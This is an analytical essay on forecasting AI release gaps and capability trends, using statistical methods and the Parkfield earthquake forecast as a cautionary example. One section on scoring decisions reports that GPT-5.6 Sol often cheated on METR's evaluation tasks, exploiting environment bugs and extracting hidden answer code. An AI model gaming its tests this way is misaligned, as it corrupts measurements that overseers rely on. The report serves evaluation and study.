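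Some of these dates are debatable. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but didn't release the full model until 5 November. Using that date would change the first two gaps to 512 and 205 days but leave the average the same, because GPT-2 is neither the first nor the last event. The last date does affect the average. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but lists the global rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT under 7 October. Using the October date would make the final gap 426 days.

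When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the four completed gaps averaged 653.5 days. Adding that average to the release date predicts GPT-6 in late May 2027, but GPT-6 Astra arrived more than eight months before then.

That miss is unsurprising given how wide the prediction interval is. Under the lognormal model, the typical gap among the first four is 568 days and the log standard deviation is 0.65. The 95% prediction interval for the next gap extends 3.18 × 0.65 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 2.3, in each direction on the log scale. That is a factor of 10 either way, so the interval runs from 57 days to 15.5 years. The model gave roughly a one-in-three chance of a gap of 392 days or less, so the actual date fits the model, but with an interval this wide, almost any date would have fit.

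Assuming exponential gaps would have given an interval of 17 days to 10.8 years. Its upper limit is lower than the lognormal model's, even though the exponential process is more erratic, because the exponential model has only one unknown, the mean. The lognormal model also requires an estimate of the spread, and four gaps provide a poor one. Adding GPT-6 Astra's gap narrows the lognormal interval for the following gap to between 89 days and 8.5 years.

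### Versions and training runs

The forecast for GPT-6 depends on whether GPT-4.5 counts as a release in the series. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model for chat so far, so leaving it out because of the decimal point seems arbitrary. Including it splits the 877-day gap before GPT-5 into gaps of 716 and 161 days. The total time stays at 2,614 days, but dividing it by five gaps instead of four cuts the average to 523 days and moves the forecast from May 2027 to January 2027. The prediction interval becomes 43 days to 11.5 years.

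The second count's forecast, January 2027, is closer to what happened, but that doesn't make the count correct. Both counts cover the same history, and one decision about a name moved the forecast by more than four months.

Version numbers are also a poor guide to progress. In Epoch AI's table of model scores, GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored 0.16 points lower on the ECI. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5, yet it falls within a single gap between whole-number versions. OpenAI's o1 has no GPT number, although it led the index for longer than any other model since GPT-4.

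After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on 17 November, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Counting GPT-6 Astra and each of these later dates as events gives four gaps in 75 days, an average of 19 days. Counting only whole version numbers gives a latest gap of 392 days. The estimated cycle is therefore less than three weeks or more than a year, depending on which releases the forecaster counts.

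Neither figure is the length of a training cycle. One large training run can produce several products, because developers can make smaller or more specialised models from a large one. Some models are also never released. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the two models were trained with methods similar to Astra's, which leaves open how much new large-scale training each one needed.

A forecaster should therefore choose a counting rule that fits the question before looking at the average. Counting releases can help predict when a company will next offer a better product, but predicting when it will next complete a large training run requires estimates of computing power and training dates, which are harder to get.

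### The gap that has not ended

The latest gap is almost always still open. An analyst who averages only the completed gaps ignores how long the current one has already lasted. Statisticians call the open gap a censored observation, because they know its minimum length but not its full length.

Suppose someone had updated the GPT forecast on 7 August 2026, a year after GPT-5, and GPT-6 had still not been released. If gaps are exponentially distributed, the best estimate of the mean gap is the total time observed, including the open gap, divided by the number of completed gaps. That gives (2,614 + 365)/4, or 745 days, compared with 654 a year earlier. Each day without a release adds a quarter of a day to the estimate. Leaving out open gaps therefore biases the estimate downwards, most of all for a developer that has slowed down or stopped.

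With more regular gaps, the time already elapsed shortens the expected remaining wait, but it also suggests that the cycle may be longer than the earlier gaps implied. If the cycle length is well known, the first effect is larger, and an overdue event becomes more likely each month. With only four gaps, the second effect can outweigh the first.

In the lognormal model for the GPT series, for example, the median wait for GPT-6 was 568 days on the day GPT-5 was released. After a year without GPT-6, the median total wait would be 765 days, with 400 remaining. After two years, it would be about 1,200 days, with 470 remaining, so the second year without a release would lengthen the median remaining wait by about 70 days.

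A gap can also seem open because the list of events is missing a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted releases by five developers and gave Meta an annual rate of zero in the second quarter of 2026, reasoning that the company had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score less than one point below Claude Opus 4.6's. The gap that SwiftAlerts treated as open had therefore ended after about a year.

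### When the cycle changes

All of these intervals assume that old and new gaps come from the same distribution, which is probably not true for AI training. Based on 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they appeared, Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. In an earlier analysis of 63 models from the top ten since 2018, Epoch AI found 1.53-fold growth a year, with a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of 1.37 to 1.71.

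At 1.4-fold growth a year, training time doubles about every two years. The average duration of runs spread evenly across the past four years is therefore roughly that of a typical run two years ago, or about half that of a current one. Adding more old runs would make the average look more precise but move it further from the present value. Fitting a trend to the logarithm of the duration, as Epoch AI did, corrects for this but brings back the problem of estimating a slope.

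The growth can't continue for ever, and Epoch AI's explanation of why rests on a simple trade-off. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date. A longer run allows more computation, but the developer has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

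This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35-fold, or about 4-fold combined. The natural logarithm of that gives g = 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs would reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, the incentive to lengthen runs should disappear, and a forecast that extended the trend would overshoot.

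The last three release gaps in the numbered GPT series fell from 1,020 to 877 to 392 days, even though training runs were getting longer. This is possible because a developer can train several models in parallel and keep improving a model after its largest run has ended. Training time limits the pace of releases only if a developer finishes one model before it starts the next.

Several counts from 2026 also suggest faster releases. SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic's annual rate of major releases had roughly tripled since 2023, to six, and that OpenAI's had more than doubled, to five. SwiftAlerts took the idea for the count from Ethan Mollick, who had suggested that companies whose AI helps build its successors should ship faster over time. It warns that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern. The counts are also very small. Six releases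 in a year mean an average gap of 61 days, but if the gaps are exponentially distributed, the true average could be from 28 to 166 days.

Pooling developers gives larger samples. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, a machine-made tally of ten developers, counts 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. With 84 events, chance has little effect on the average, though the tally itself may contain errors. But the result measures how often any of the ten companies releases something, and that rate would rise if more of them took part, even if each company took as long as before.

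Pauses in training complicate the record further, and release dates can hide them completely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training of its most advanced models on 1 October 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after it began and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. Someone looking only at release dates would have seen an unusually busy fortnight and missed the pause.

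The eleven-day pause is less than 3% of the latest gap between whole GPT versions, so it hardly affects an estimate of the long cycle. A pause of several months would affect the estimate, and the analyst would have to decide whether to count pauses as part of the cycle being forecast or subtract them and forecast them separately.

### The Parkfield forecast

Seismologists made this kind of forecast for the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, a small town in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, with an average gap of 21.9 years. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, forecast the next one for around January 1988, and before 1993. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* describes this as the first earthquake prediction approved by the United States' national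 evaluation council. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the forecast window ended.

The 1934 earthquake made a precise forecast difficult because it came about a decade early. Bakun and Lindh proposed that stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a fixed threshold, when the fault must fail. In their model, another shock can trigger a failure earlier, and a magnitude 5 foreshock 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake might have done so. The model does not allow an earthquake to be late. The 1966 earthquake seemed to support the model because it came 44 years after the 1922 earthquake, almost exactly twice the average gap.

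They therefore left out 1934 and fitted a line to the other five dates, still counting 1966 as the sixth event. The line gave a 95% interval of 1988.0 ± 5.2 years. Refitting it to the published dates reproduces both figures and shows that this is a prediction interval with three degrees of freedom.

A line through event dates assumes independent noise around a fixed timetable, while a model based on gaps restarts the clock after every event. Applied to the same history, the two assumptions give similar central dates but very different ranges:

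| Method | Central date | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line through five dates, without 1934 | January 1988 | late 1982 to early 1993 |
| Line through all six dates | early 1983 | mid-1966 to late 1999 |
| Lognormal gaps, all five | mid-1987 | 1973 to 2027 |

Restoring the 1934 event more than triples the width of the fitted line's interval, but the interval still ends almost five years before the 2004 event. Only the gap model's interval includes 2004. The last two rows show how much of the forecast's precision came from leaving out one event and assuming that events followed a timetable. They were calculated with the outcome known, so they can't prove that a forecaster in 1985 should have chosen the gap model.

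Bakun and Lindh wrote in a note at the end of the paper that the interval's significance was extremely limited because the sample was so small and the errors did not look normally distributed. They also gave a 67% probability of an earthquake by spring 1993 from a separate analysis, and 31% if earthquakes happened at random at the average rate, but people remembered the 95% figure.

Before the deadline passed, Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of 1934 ad hoc and put the probability of an earthquake from 1985 to 1993 at about 60%, give or take 20 points. The lognormal gap model gives a similar probability, 54%, of an earthquake before 1993 given that none had happened by the start of 1985. It also gives a 15% chance of a wait lasting until September 2004 or longer, so the actual delay was only somewhat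 unusual.

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, also objected to how the forecast handled censoring. The original interval was two-sided and began in late 1982, but by 1985 seismologists knew that the earthquake had not yet come. Savage argued that a one-sided interval, ending in October 1991, would have been more appropriate. So on its own assumptions, the forecast had failed more than a year before its official deadline. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*, a review written while seismologists were still waiting for the earthquake, described the studies behind the 95% figure as over-simplified.

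The 2004 earthquake broke the expected section of the fault at the expected magnitude. *Comparison with the forecast*, a page by the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), accepts that the timing "clearly failed" but argues that the earthquake was not late by current standards. The standard deviation of the gaps between such earthquakes is typically 0.3 to 0.7 times their mean, and CISN puts Parkfield's figure at 0.44 with 2004 included. That is a reasonable defence of the view that earthquakes there recur with some regularity. It doesn't justify the narrow window of the 1985 forecast, because Bakun and Lindh had assumed much more regularity.

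Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, doubt even the weaker claim. They point out that an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely by chance, and argue that the evidence for regular repetition rests largely on selected data. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report both the view that the timing may not be random and the view that choosing in advance which magnitudes to count may have created the apparent pattern. Deciding whether GPT-4.5 belongs in a series of releases raises the same problem.

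Physical explanations also do not fully account for the delay. According to Harris and Arrowsmith, a nearby earthquake in 1983 may have postponed the Parkfield one by up to a few years, much less than the 16 years between the central forecast and the event. Long before 2004, the fault had built up as much strain as the 1966 earthquake released.

The experiment was still useful, because the forecast had led scientists to fill the area with instruments. Harris and Arrowsmith call the 2004 earthquake the best recorded in the world up to that time. The instruments detected no significant warning signs before it, and Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, recommended concentrating on better predictions of where damaging shaking will occur and how strong it will be.

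## How one unusual observation moves the estimate

Removing one earthquake gave the Parkfield forecast most of its apparent precision. In a short series, a single unusual value can also change the estimated pace. The size of the change depends on when the value occurs and how far it is from the trend in the other values.

### Leverage and influence

Leverage describes how strongly an observation's position in time lets it pull the fitted line. For an observation at date x, it is

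h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx

If the value at one date rises by one doubling, the fitted line there rises by h doublings, where h is the leverage of that date. Leverage is smallest in the middle of the period and largest at the two ends. It depends only on the dates, so an analyst can calculate it before seeing any results. The leverages add up to 2 because a line has two parameters, so with five observations the average is 0.4.

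Influence is how much the estimate changes when someone removes or alters an observation. An observation needs both leverage and an unusual value to have much influence on the slope. A model at the end of the series has no influence if it lies exactly on the line through the others, and a model in the middle can be far off the line but barely change its slope.

GPT-5 is close to the middle of the five example models. Its measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR enlarged its task suite, but using the old value changes the doubling time only from 109.0 to 108.8 days. The old value does increase the scatter around the line, which widens the 95% interval from 79–174 days to 73–212 days. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were lower by the same factor, the doubling time would be 128 days.

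For evenly spaced observations, the effect of the last value has a simple formula. The least-squares slope is a sum in which each value has the weight (x − x̄)/Sxx. The last observation is (n − 1)/2 spacings from the middle, and Sxx is n(n² − 1)/12. Dividing one by the other shows that raising the last value by Δ doublings raises the slope by

6Δ / (n(n + 1))

The random-walk estimate uses only the first and last values, so raising the last value by Δ raises the estimated slope by Δ/(n − 1). The next table assumes a true pace of one doubling per observation and a last value that is one doubling too high.

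| Observations | Leverage of the last one | Error in the least-squares slope | Error in the random-walk slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 5% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.19 | 1.4% | 5% |

An error of one doubling is not extreme for a time horizon. METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. With five models, overestimating the last one's horizon by one doubling makes progress look 20% faster and the doubling time 17% shorter.

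### Leaving out one model at a time

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove each observation in turn and refit the line. With a least-squares line nobody has to do the refitting, because the change follows from the original fit. Removing an observation with residual e lowers the slope by

(x − x̄)e / (Sxx(1 − h))

An observation with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its residual understates how far it lies from the trend in the other observations. Dividing the residual by 1 − h, where h is the leverage, corrects for this. Claude Opus 4.6 lies 0.17 doublings above the line fitted to all five models, but 0.41 above the line fitted to the other four.

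Cook's distance, which the statistician Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, combines residual and leverage in one number. It adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when one observation is removed, then divides by the number of parameters times the estimated noise variance s². For a line with two parameters, this comes to

D = e²/(2s²) × h/(1 − h)²

Common rules of thumb call for a closer look when D exceeds 1, or 4/n, which is 0.8 for five observations.

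| Model left out | Leverage | Residual in doublings | Cook's distance | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 122 days |
| o3 | 0.36 | +0.31 | 0.41 | 102 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | +0.09 | 0.01 | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.41 | 102 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | +0.17 | 0.48 | 120 days |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has slightly more influence on this line than Claude Opus 4.6, which got most of the attention in 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the first model in the series and lies below the trend, which steepens the slope just as a high value at the end does. The choice of start date determines which model comes first.

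None of the five reaches either threshold, and Claude Opus 4.6 isn't unusual compared with the other four. The line through those four predicts a horizon of 9 hours on Opus 4.6's release date, with a 95% prediction interval of 1.9 to 42 hours, and METR measured 12 hours. On this evidence, people who saw a break from the trend in this value were reading too much into it. But the interval is so wide that a model would have needed a horizon of more than 42 hours to stand out.

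Leaving out a point also makes the estimate less precise. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time changes by only 11 days, but its 95% interval widens from 79–174 days to 66–690 days, because the remaining points cover a shorter period and leave only two degrees of freedom.

In a frontier series, a strong model keeps weaker, later models off the list of record-setters. If an analyst removes the strong model, some of the later ones may become records, so the analyst has to rebuild the list before refitting rather than just delete a row.

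Formulas can identify an influential point but can't explain it. The value may contain measurement error, depend on a scoring decision, come from a different kind of system, or reflect a real jump in what AI can do. Each calls for a different response.

### Measurement error

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of METR's tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for the model, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The table shows the example with these and other values for Opus 4.6 and the other four models unchanged.

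| Value for Claude Opus 4.6 | Least-squares doubling time | Random-walk doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, lower end of the 95% interval | 154 days | 149 days |
| 7 hours 11 minutes, private tasks only | 131 days | 122 days |
| 8 hours, one task different | 126 days | 115 days |
| 11 hours 59 minutes, as in the example | 109 days | 97 days |
| 20 hours, one task different | 93 days | 80 days |
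| 66 hours, upper end of the 95% interval | 70 days | 57 days |

Lee rounds the lower end of the interval to 5 hours. Using Cotra's 5.3 hours would give a doubling time of 150 days instead of 154. Either way, the uncertainty in this one measurement produces a range of doubling times nearly as wide as the 95% interval from the scatter of all five models.

The value for private tasks comes from a check on whether published tasks had inflated the results. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and excluding those tasks changes most models' horizons by 5–10% but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR traced nearly all of this drop to a few machine-learning research tasks. On one, the success rate rose from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6, and on another it rose from 25% to 100%.

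Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 also seems particularly good at optimisation problems like these. METR's analyst suspected that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. The high score on those tasks may therefore be real, but the 12-hour horizon may still be a poor summary of what the model can do on other tasks.

The shape of the fitted success curve also adds error, because a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower. When METR's analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell despite the better results because the steeper curve crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

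Errors distort a slope most when they have opposite signs at opposite ends of the series. METR corrected a modelling mistake of this kind in March 2026. The mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, with less effect on those in between. Since the weak models are mostly the old ones, this made the trend too steep. An analyst looking for outliers would probably have missed the mistake, because no single model needed to look out of place.

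Adding long tasks can reduce measurement error. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Until better data exist, the forecaster should keep the unusual value but give it less weight or a wider range, because removing it would discard the information that the model clearly did better than its predecessors.

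### Scoring decisions

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI gave METR to test in 2026, has three published time horizons. They differ because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

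| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time with GPT-5.6 Sol as a sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 137 days |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 87 days |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | under 70 days |

The last column adds each value to the five-model example, using the date of METR's report, 26 June 2026. Changing the rule doubles the estimated pace of progress, although the model and its test runs are the same.

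The rule also determines whether the model belongs in the series. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is below Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so it would not enter a frontier series and the doubling time would stay at 109 days. At 71 hours, it would set a new record and, as the latest model, have the highest leverage in the fit.

Repeating the test would not settle which value is right, because the three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks in the intended way, which may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

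METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge the model's risk, but the conclusion can't serve as new evidence about the trend, because the trend was one of its inputs.

A forecaster can deal with scoring decisions by fixing the rule before seeing the results, applying it to every model and reporting the results under alternative rules. METR has a standing rule, but applying it still takes judgement. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide the scores. The detected rate of cheating can also depend on how the instructions are worded, so two careful laboratories could get different horizons under the same rule.

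### Systems of a different kind

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The post's chart names 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

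The published figure changed slightly after release. AI Impacts quotes the original version, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that before 2012 the doubling time was about two years. Neither change affected the main conclusion, but later developments did.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a version of the same post, aims for estimates that are correct within a factor of two or three. An error that large has little effect on the slope over such a long range. A factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, and a threefold error in the last value is 1.6 doublings, so it would change a slope taken from the two end points by about 9%.

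The larger problem was that the last points were unusually large training runs. At a doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run should have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ operations, and OpenAI's figures imply roughly 1.5 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, so the actual growth was about twofold.

AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to later training runs because it used most of its compute to simulate games for training data. OpenAI's chart, which ended with AlphaGo Zero, therefore mixed the growth of ordinary training runs with one company's willingness to spend heavily on a game. OpenAI had also chosen the systems in the chart partly because they used a lot of compute for their time, which made unusually large runs more likely to be included.

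Removing AlphaGo Zero would not have been enough to correct the estimate. The largest earlier run among OpenAI's worked examples is Google's translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations). That is about 13,600 times AlexNet's compute, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months between the two systems. But OpenAI reached the 79 by taking figures for a research version, assuming the production version needed 10 to 100 times as much compute, and multiplying by the geometric mean, about 32. Without that multiplier, the doubling time would be 5.5 months, so this one assumption affected the estimate as much as the game-playing systems did.

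Epoch AI later used far more data to estimate that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, a doubling time of 5.9 months. It also estimated growth for frontier models, which it defined as the ten largest by compute when released. It left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, out of its main result for frontier models because it considered them untypical of modern machine learning.

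| Model of growth fitted to frontier models | With both AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One constant rate, 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold a year | 5.3-fold a year |
| Change of rate around 2018, recent rate | 3.3-fold a year | 4.2-fold a year |
| Change of rate and jump in level around 2018, recent rate | 4.4-fold a year | 4.8-fold a year |

Excluding the two AlphaGo systems makes no difference to the first row because they date from 2017, near the middle of the period, where leverage is low. They add scatter without changing the slope. When Epoch AI splits the series around 2018, the two systems fall at the end of the early segment and close to the start of the late one. Their high values there make early growth look faster and later growth look slower. The recent doubling time is 7.0 months with them and 5.8 months without them. Over five years, including them gives 390-fold growth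 rather than 1,300-fold.

The third row keeps the AlphaGo systems in the data but allows the fitted line to jump as well as bend. The line then no longer has to connect the high values of 2017 with the lower ones that follow, and the recent rate comes out at 4.4-fold, close to Epoch AI's preferred 4.2. With the AlphaGo systems included, Epoch AI's own comparison also favours the model with a jump over the one without. However, the jump adds a parameter, and five or ten observations are rarely enough to support it.

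Epoch AI warns that neither the growth rates nor the date of the slowdown is robust, because they depend on where the break is placed, how outliers are treated and whether the fit allows a jump. It recommends a rounded estimate of 4- to 5-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of 5.2 to 6 months. That level of precision seems right, because its alternative fits for frontier models range from 3.3- to 4.8-fold a year.

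A dispute over xAI's Grok 3 concerned a different quantity, the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. A 2025 estimate found that this compute fell about 57-fold a year as a weighted average across capability levels, or 16-fold at the median level. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the higher levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, so the trend at that level began with an apparent efficiency gain that had not actually occurred within that week. The estimated reduction at that level was about 30,000-fold a year.

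A critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were the main cause of the overall result, and that both developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both models lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause, but still considered the change large for two data points and thought most of it came from Grok 3. Grok 3 raised the average but did not create the finding of rapid progress. The median was the better summary because one extreme level could not move it.

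The leave-one-out results for single levels were much less stable. At one level, only three models defined the trend, and removing one of them could change the estimate from 70-fold a year to anything between 1.15-fold and 10 million-fold.

When a system differs in kind, the forecaster first needs to specify which series the forecast covers. A forecast of compute for language models can leave out AlphaGo Zero, but it is a valid observation for a forecast of the largest training run of any type, even though it makes the trend noisier. The critic of the Grok 3 result similarly proposed separate estimates for catching up with inefficient models and with efficient ones.

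### Real jumps

An unusual value may also be correct, as when a new training method raises capability in one step. Removing it would discard the most important event in the series. Including it in a straight-line fit is also a mistake if the jump happened only once, because the one-time gain steepens the line and makes the pace look permanently faster.

A real jump and a measurement error look the same at first, but later observations distinguish them. Suppose a series doubles with each observation, but the fifth value is one doubling above that trend. Later values will return to the trend if the fifth was an error, or stay one doubling above it if the jump was lasting.

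| Observations so far | Excess in the slope if the fifth value was an error | Excess if the jump lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 9% | 23% |
| 7 | 4% | 21% |
| 9 | none | 17% |

If only the fifth value is unusual, the resulting error in the random-walk estimate disappears when a sixth value arrives, because the fifth is no longer the last. A lasting jump affects both the random-walk estimate and the least-squares slope, and its effect fades slowly even though the underlying pace never changed.

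Waiting for two more models is therefore an easy test when a decision can wait that long. When it can't, the forecaster can make two forecasts, one that treats the value as an error and one that raises the level but keeps the old slope. Analysts faced this choice with Claude Mythos Preview's jump on the AECI. In the five-model example, the second forecast would start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and double every 120 days, the pace of the earlier four models.

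Other measures can help in the meantime. If several unrelated benchmarks jump at the same time, an error in one of them is unlikely to explain the jump. This evidence is weaker when the benchmarks share tasks or a developer has chosen which scores to publish.

### Excluding points after seeing them

The best argument for excluding an unusual observation is that least squares fits every value in the table, regardless of its source. If someone includes AlphaGo Zero in a table of language models, it will affect the estimated trend for language models. When an analyst knows that a value comes from a broken test or a different kind of system, keeping it for the sake of objectivity makes the estimate worse, and with only five observations, the other four can't offset the error.

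The argument against excluding an unusual value is that people look for reasons to exclude values mainly when they are surprising. Values near the line may contain just as many errors, but people are less likely to check them. The remaining data then agree with the analyst's expectations partly because the analyst removed values that didn't. In a series this short, the choice of what to exclude can change the estimate considerably. Leaving out two of the five example models gives a doubling time between 95 and 158 days, depending on which two, and an analyst could easily find a respectable reason for the choice that produces either extreme. The longest doubling time comes from dropping Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models with the highest leverage.

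Excluding an unusual observation also makes the remaining data look less noisy than the process that produced them. Claude Opus 4.5 has the largest residual of the five models, and dropping it lowers the estimated noise by 18%, though nothing suggests that its measurement was worse than the others. The interval still widens, because with so few models the increase in the Student-t multiplier outweighs the drop in estimated noise. If there were twenty models, the multiplier would hardly change, and dropping the one with the largest residual would usually narrow the interval without justification.

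A useful test of an exclusion is whether the analyst would have made it if the observation had landed on the line. Epoch AI's description of the AlphaGo systems partly passes, because it concerns how they used compute, not how much. But it also fits other game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, and Epoch AI names only the two outliers. Bakun and Lindh's removal of the 1934 earthquake does worse, because their reason for treating it as special was that it came too early.

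The safest practice is to publish the estimate with and without the disputed point, as Epoch AI did, and to write the exclusion rule so that it also applies to future observations. Some estimators also limit the influence of an extreme value without removing it. With either method, the extreme value still matters for prediction. A trend fitted without AlphaGo Zero may describe typical growth better, but the range of a forecast for the largest training run of any kind has to allow for another system like it.

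## Robust estimators and what they cost in small samples

Robust estimators limit how much a single value can change the result, so an analyst can keep an unusual observation without giving it full weight. They apply the same rule to every observation, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which model looks wrong.

Two numbers usually describe a robust estimator, its breakdown point and its efficiency. The breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that, if corrupted, can move the estimate without limit. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) compares the mean with the median. One bad value among n can move the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, while the median's is about half. Efficiency is the estimator's precision on clean data relative to the best available estimator. It is a ratio of variances, so an efficiency of 64% means a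 standard error 25% larger than the best estimator's.

Textbooks mostly quote both numbers for infinitely large samples. At five or ten observations they can be badly misleading.

### Limits on large residuals

Least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, so a residual of two doublings counts four times as much as a residual of one. Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of absolute residuals, so the larger residual counts only twice as much. The fitted line always passes through at least two of the observations. With normally distributed noise, the method's efficiency is about 64%, the same as the median's.

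Peter Huber's M-estimator is a compromise between the two. It minimises the sum of

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ ks, and ks|r| − k²s²/2 otherwise

Here s is an estimate of the typical size of a residual, and k is a constant, usually around 1.5. Small residuals are treated as in least squares, and large ones as in least absolute deviations. With k = 1.345, the estimator is 95% efficient when the noise is normal.

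A regression with Student-t errors has a similar effect because it assumes that large deviations are fairly common. Maximum likelihood then gives each observation the weight (ν + 1)/(ν + r²/σ²), where r is the observation's residual, σ the scale of the noise and ν the degrees of freedom. With ν = 4, an observation four scale units from the line has a fifth of the weight it would have if it lay on the line. The analyst normally has to choose ν, because a handful of residuals is too few to estimate how heavy the tails are.

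All three methods assess an observation by its residual, but an observation with high leverage can pull the line towards itself until its residual looks ordinary. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, showed this with 30 simulated points around a line with a slope of 1 and a cluster of 20 bad points far to the right. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, with the largest residuals at good points, and Huber's estimator gave virtually the same line.

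The same thing happens with the five example models if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is set to 66 hours, the top of its 95% interval. The least-squares line then misses Opus 4.6 by 1.21 doublings and Claude Opus 4.5, whose value hasn't changed, by 1.37. Huber's estimator (with k = 1.345 and s taken from the median residual) therefore gives Opus 4.5 less weight. The resulting doubling time is 66 days, which is further from the original 109 days than the least-squares estimate of 70.

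Least absolute deviations does much better here, although its formal breakdown point is also 1/n. If Opus 4.6 had a very high value, tilting the line upwards around o3 to follow it would add 1.31 doublings of residual at the other models for each doubling removed at Opus 4.6. That would increase the total absolute residual, which the method minimizes, so the line doesn't tilt. The estimated doubling time can't fall below 89 days, however high Opus 4.6's value is.

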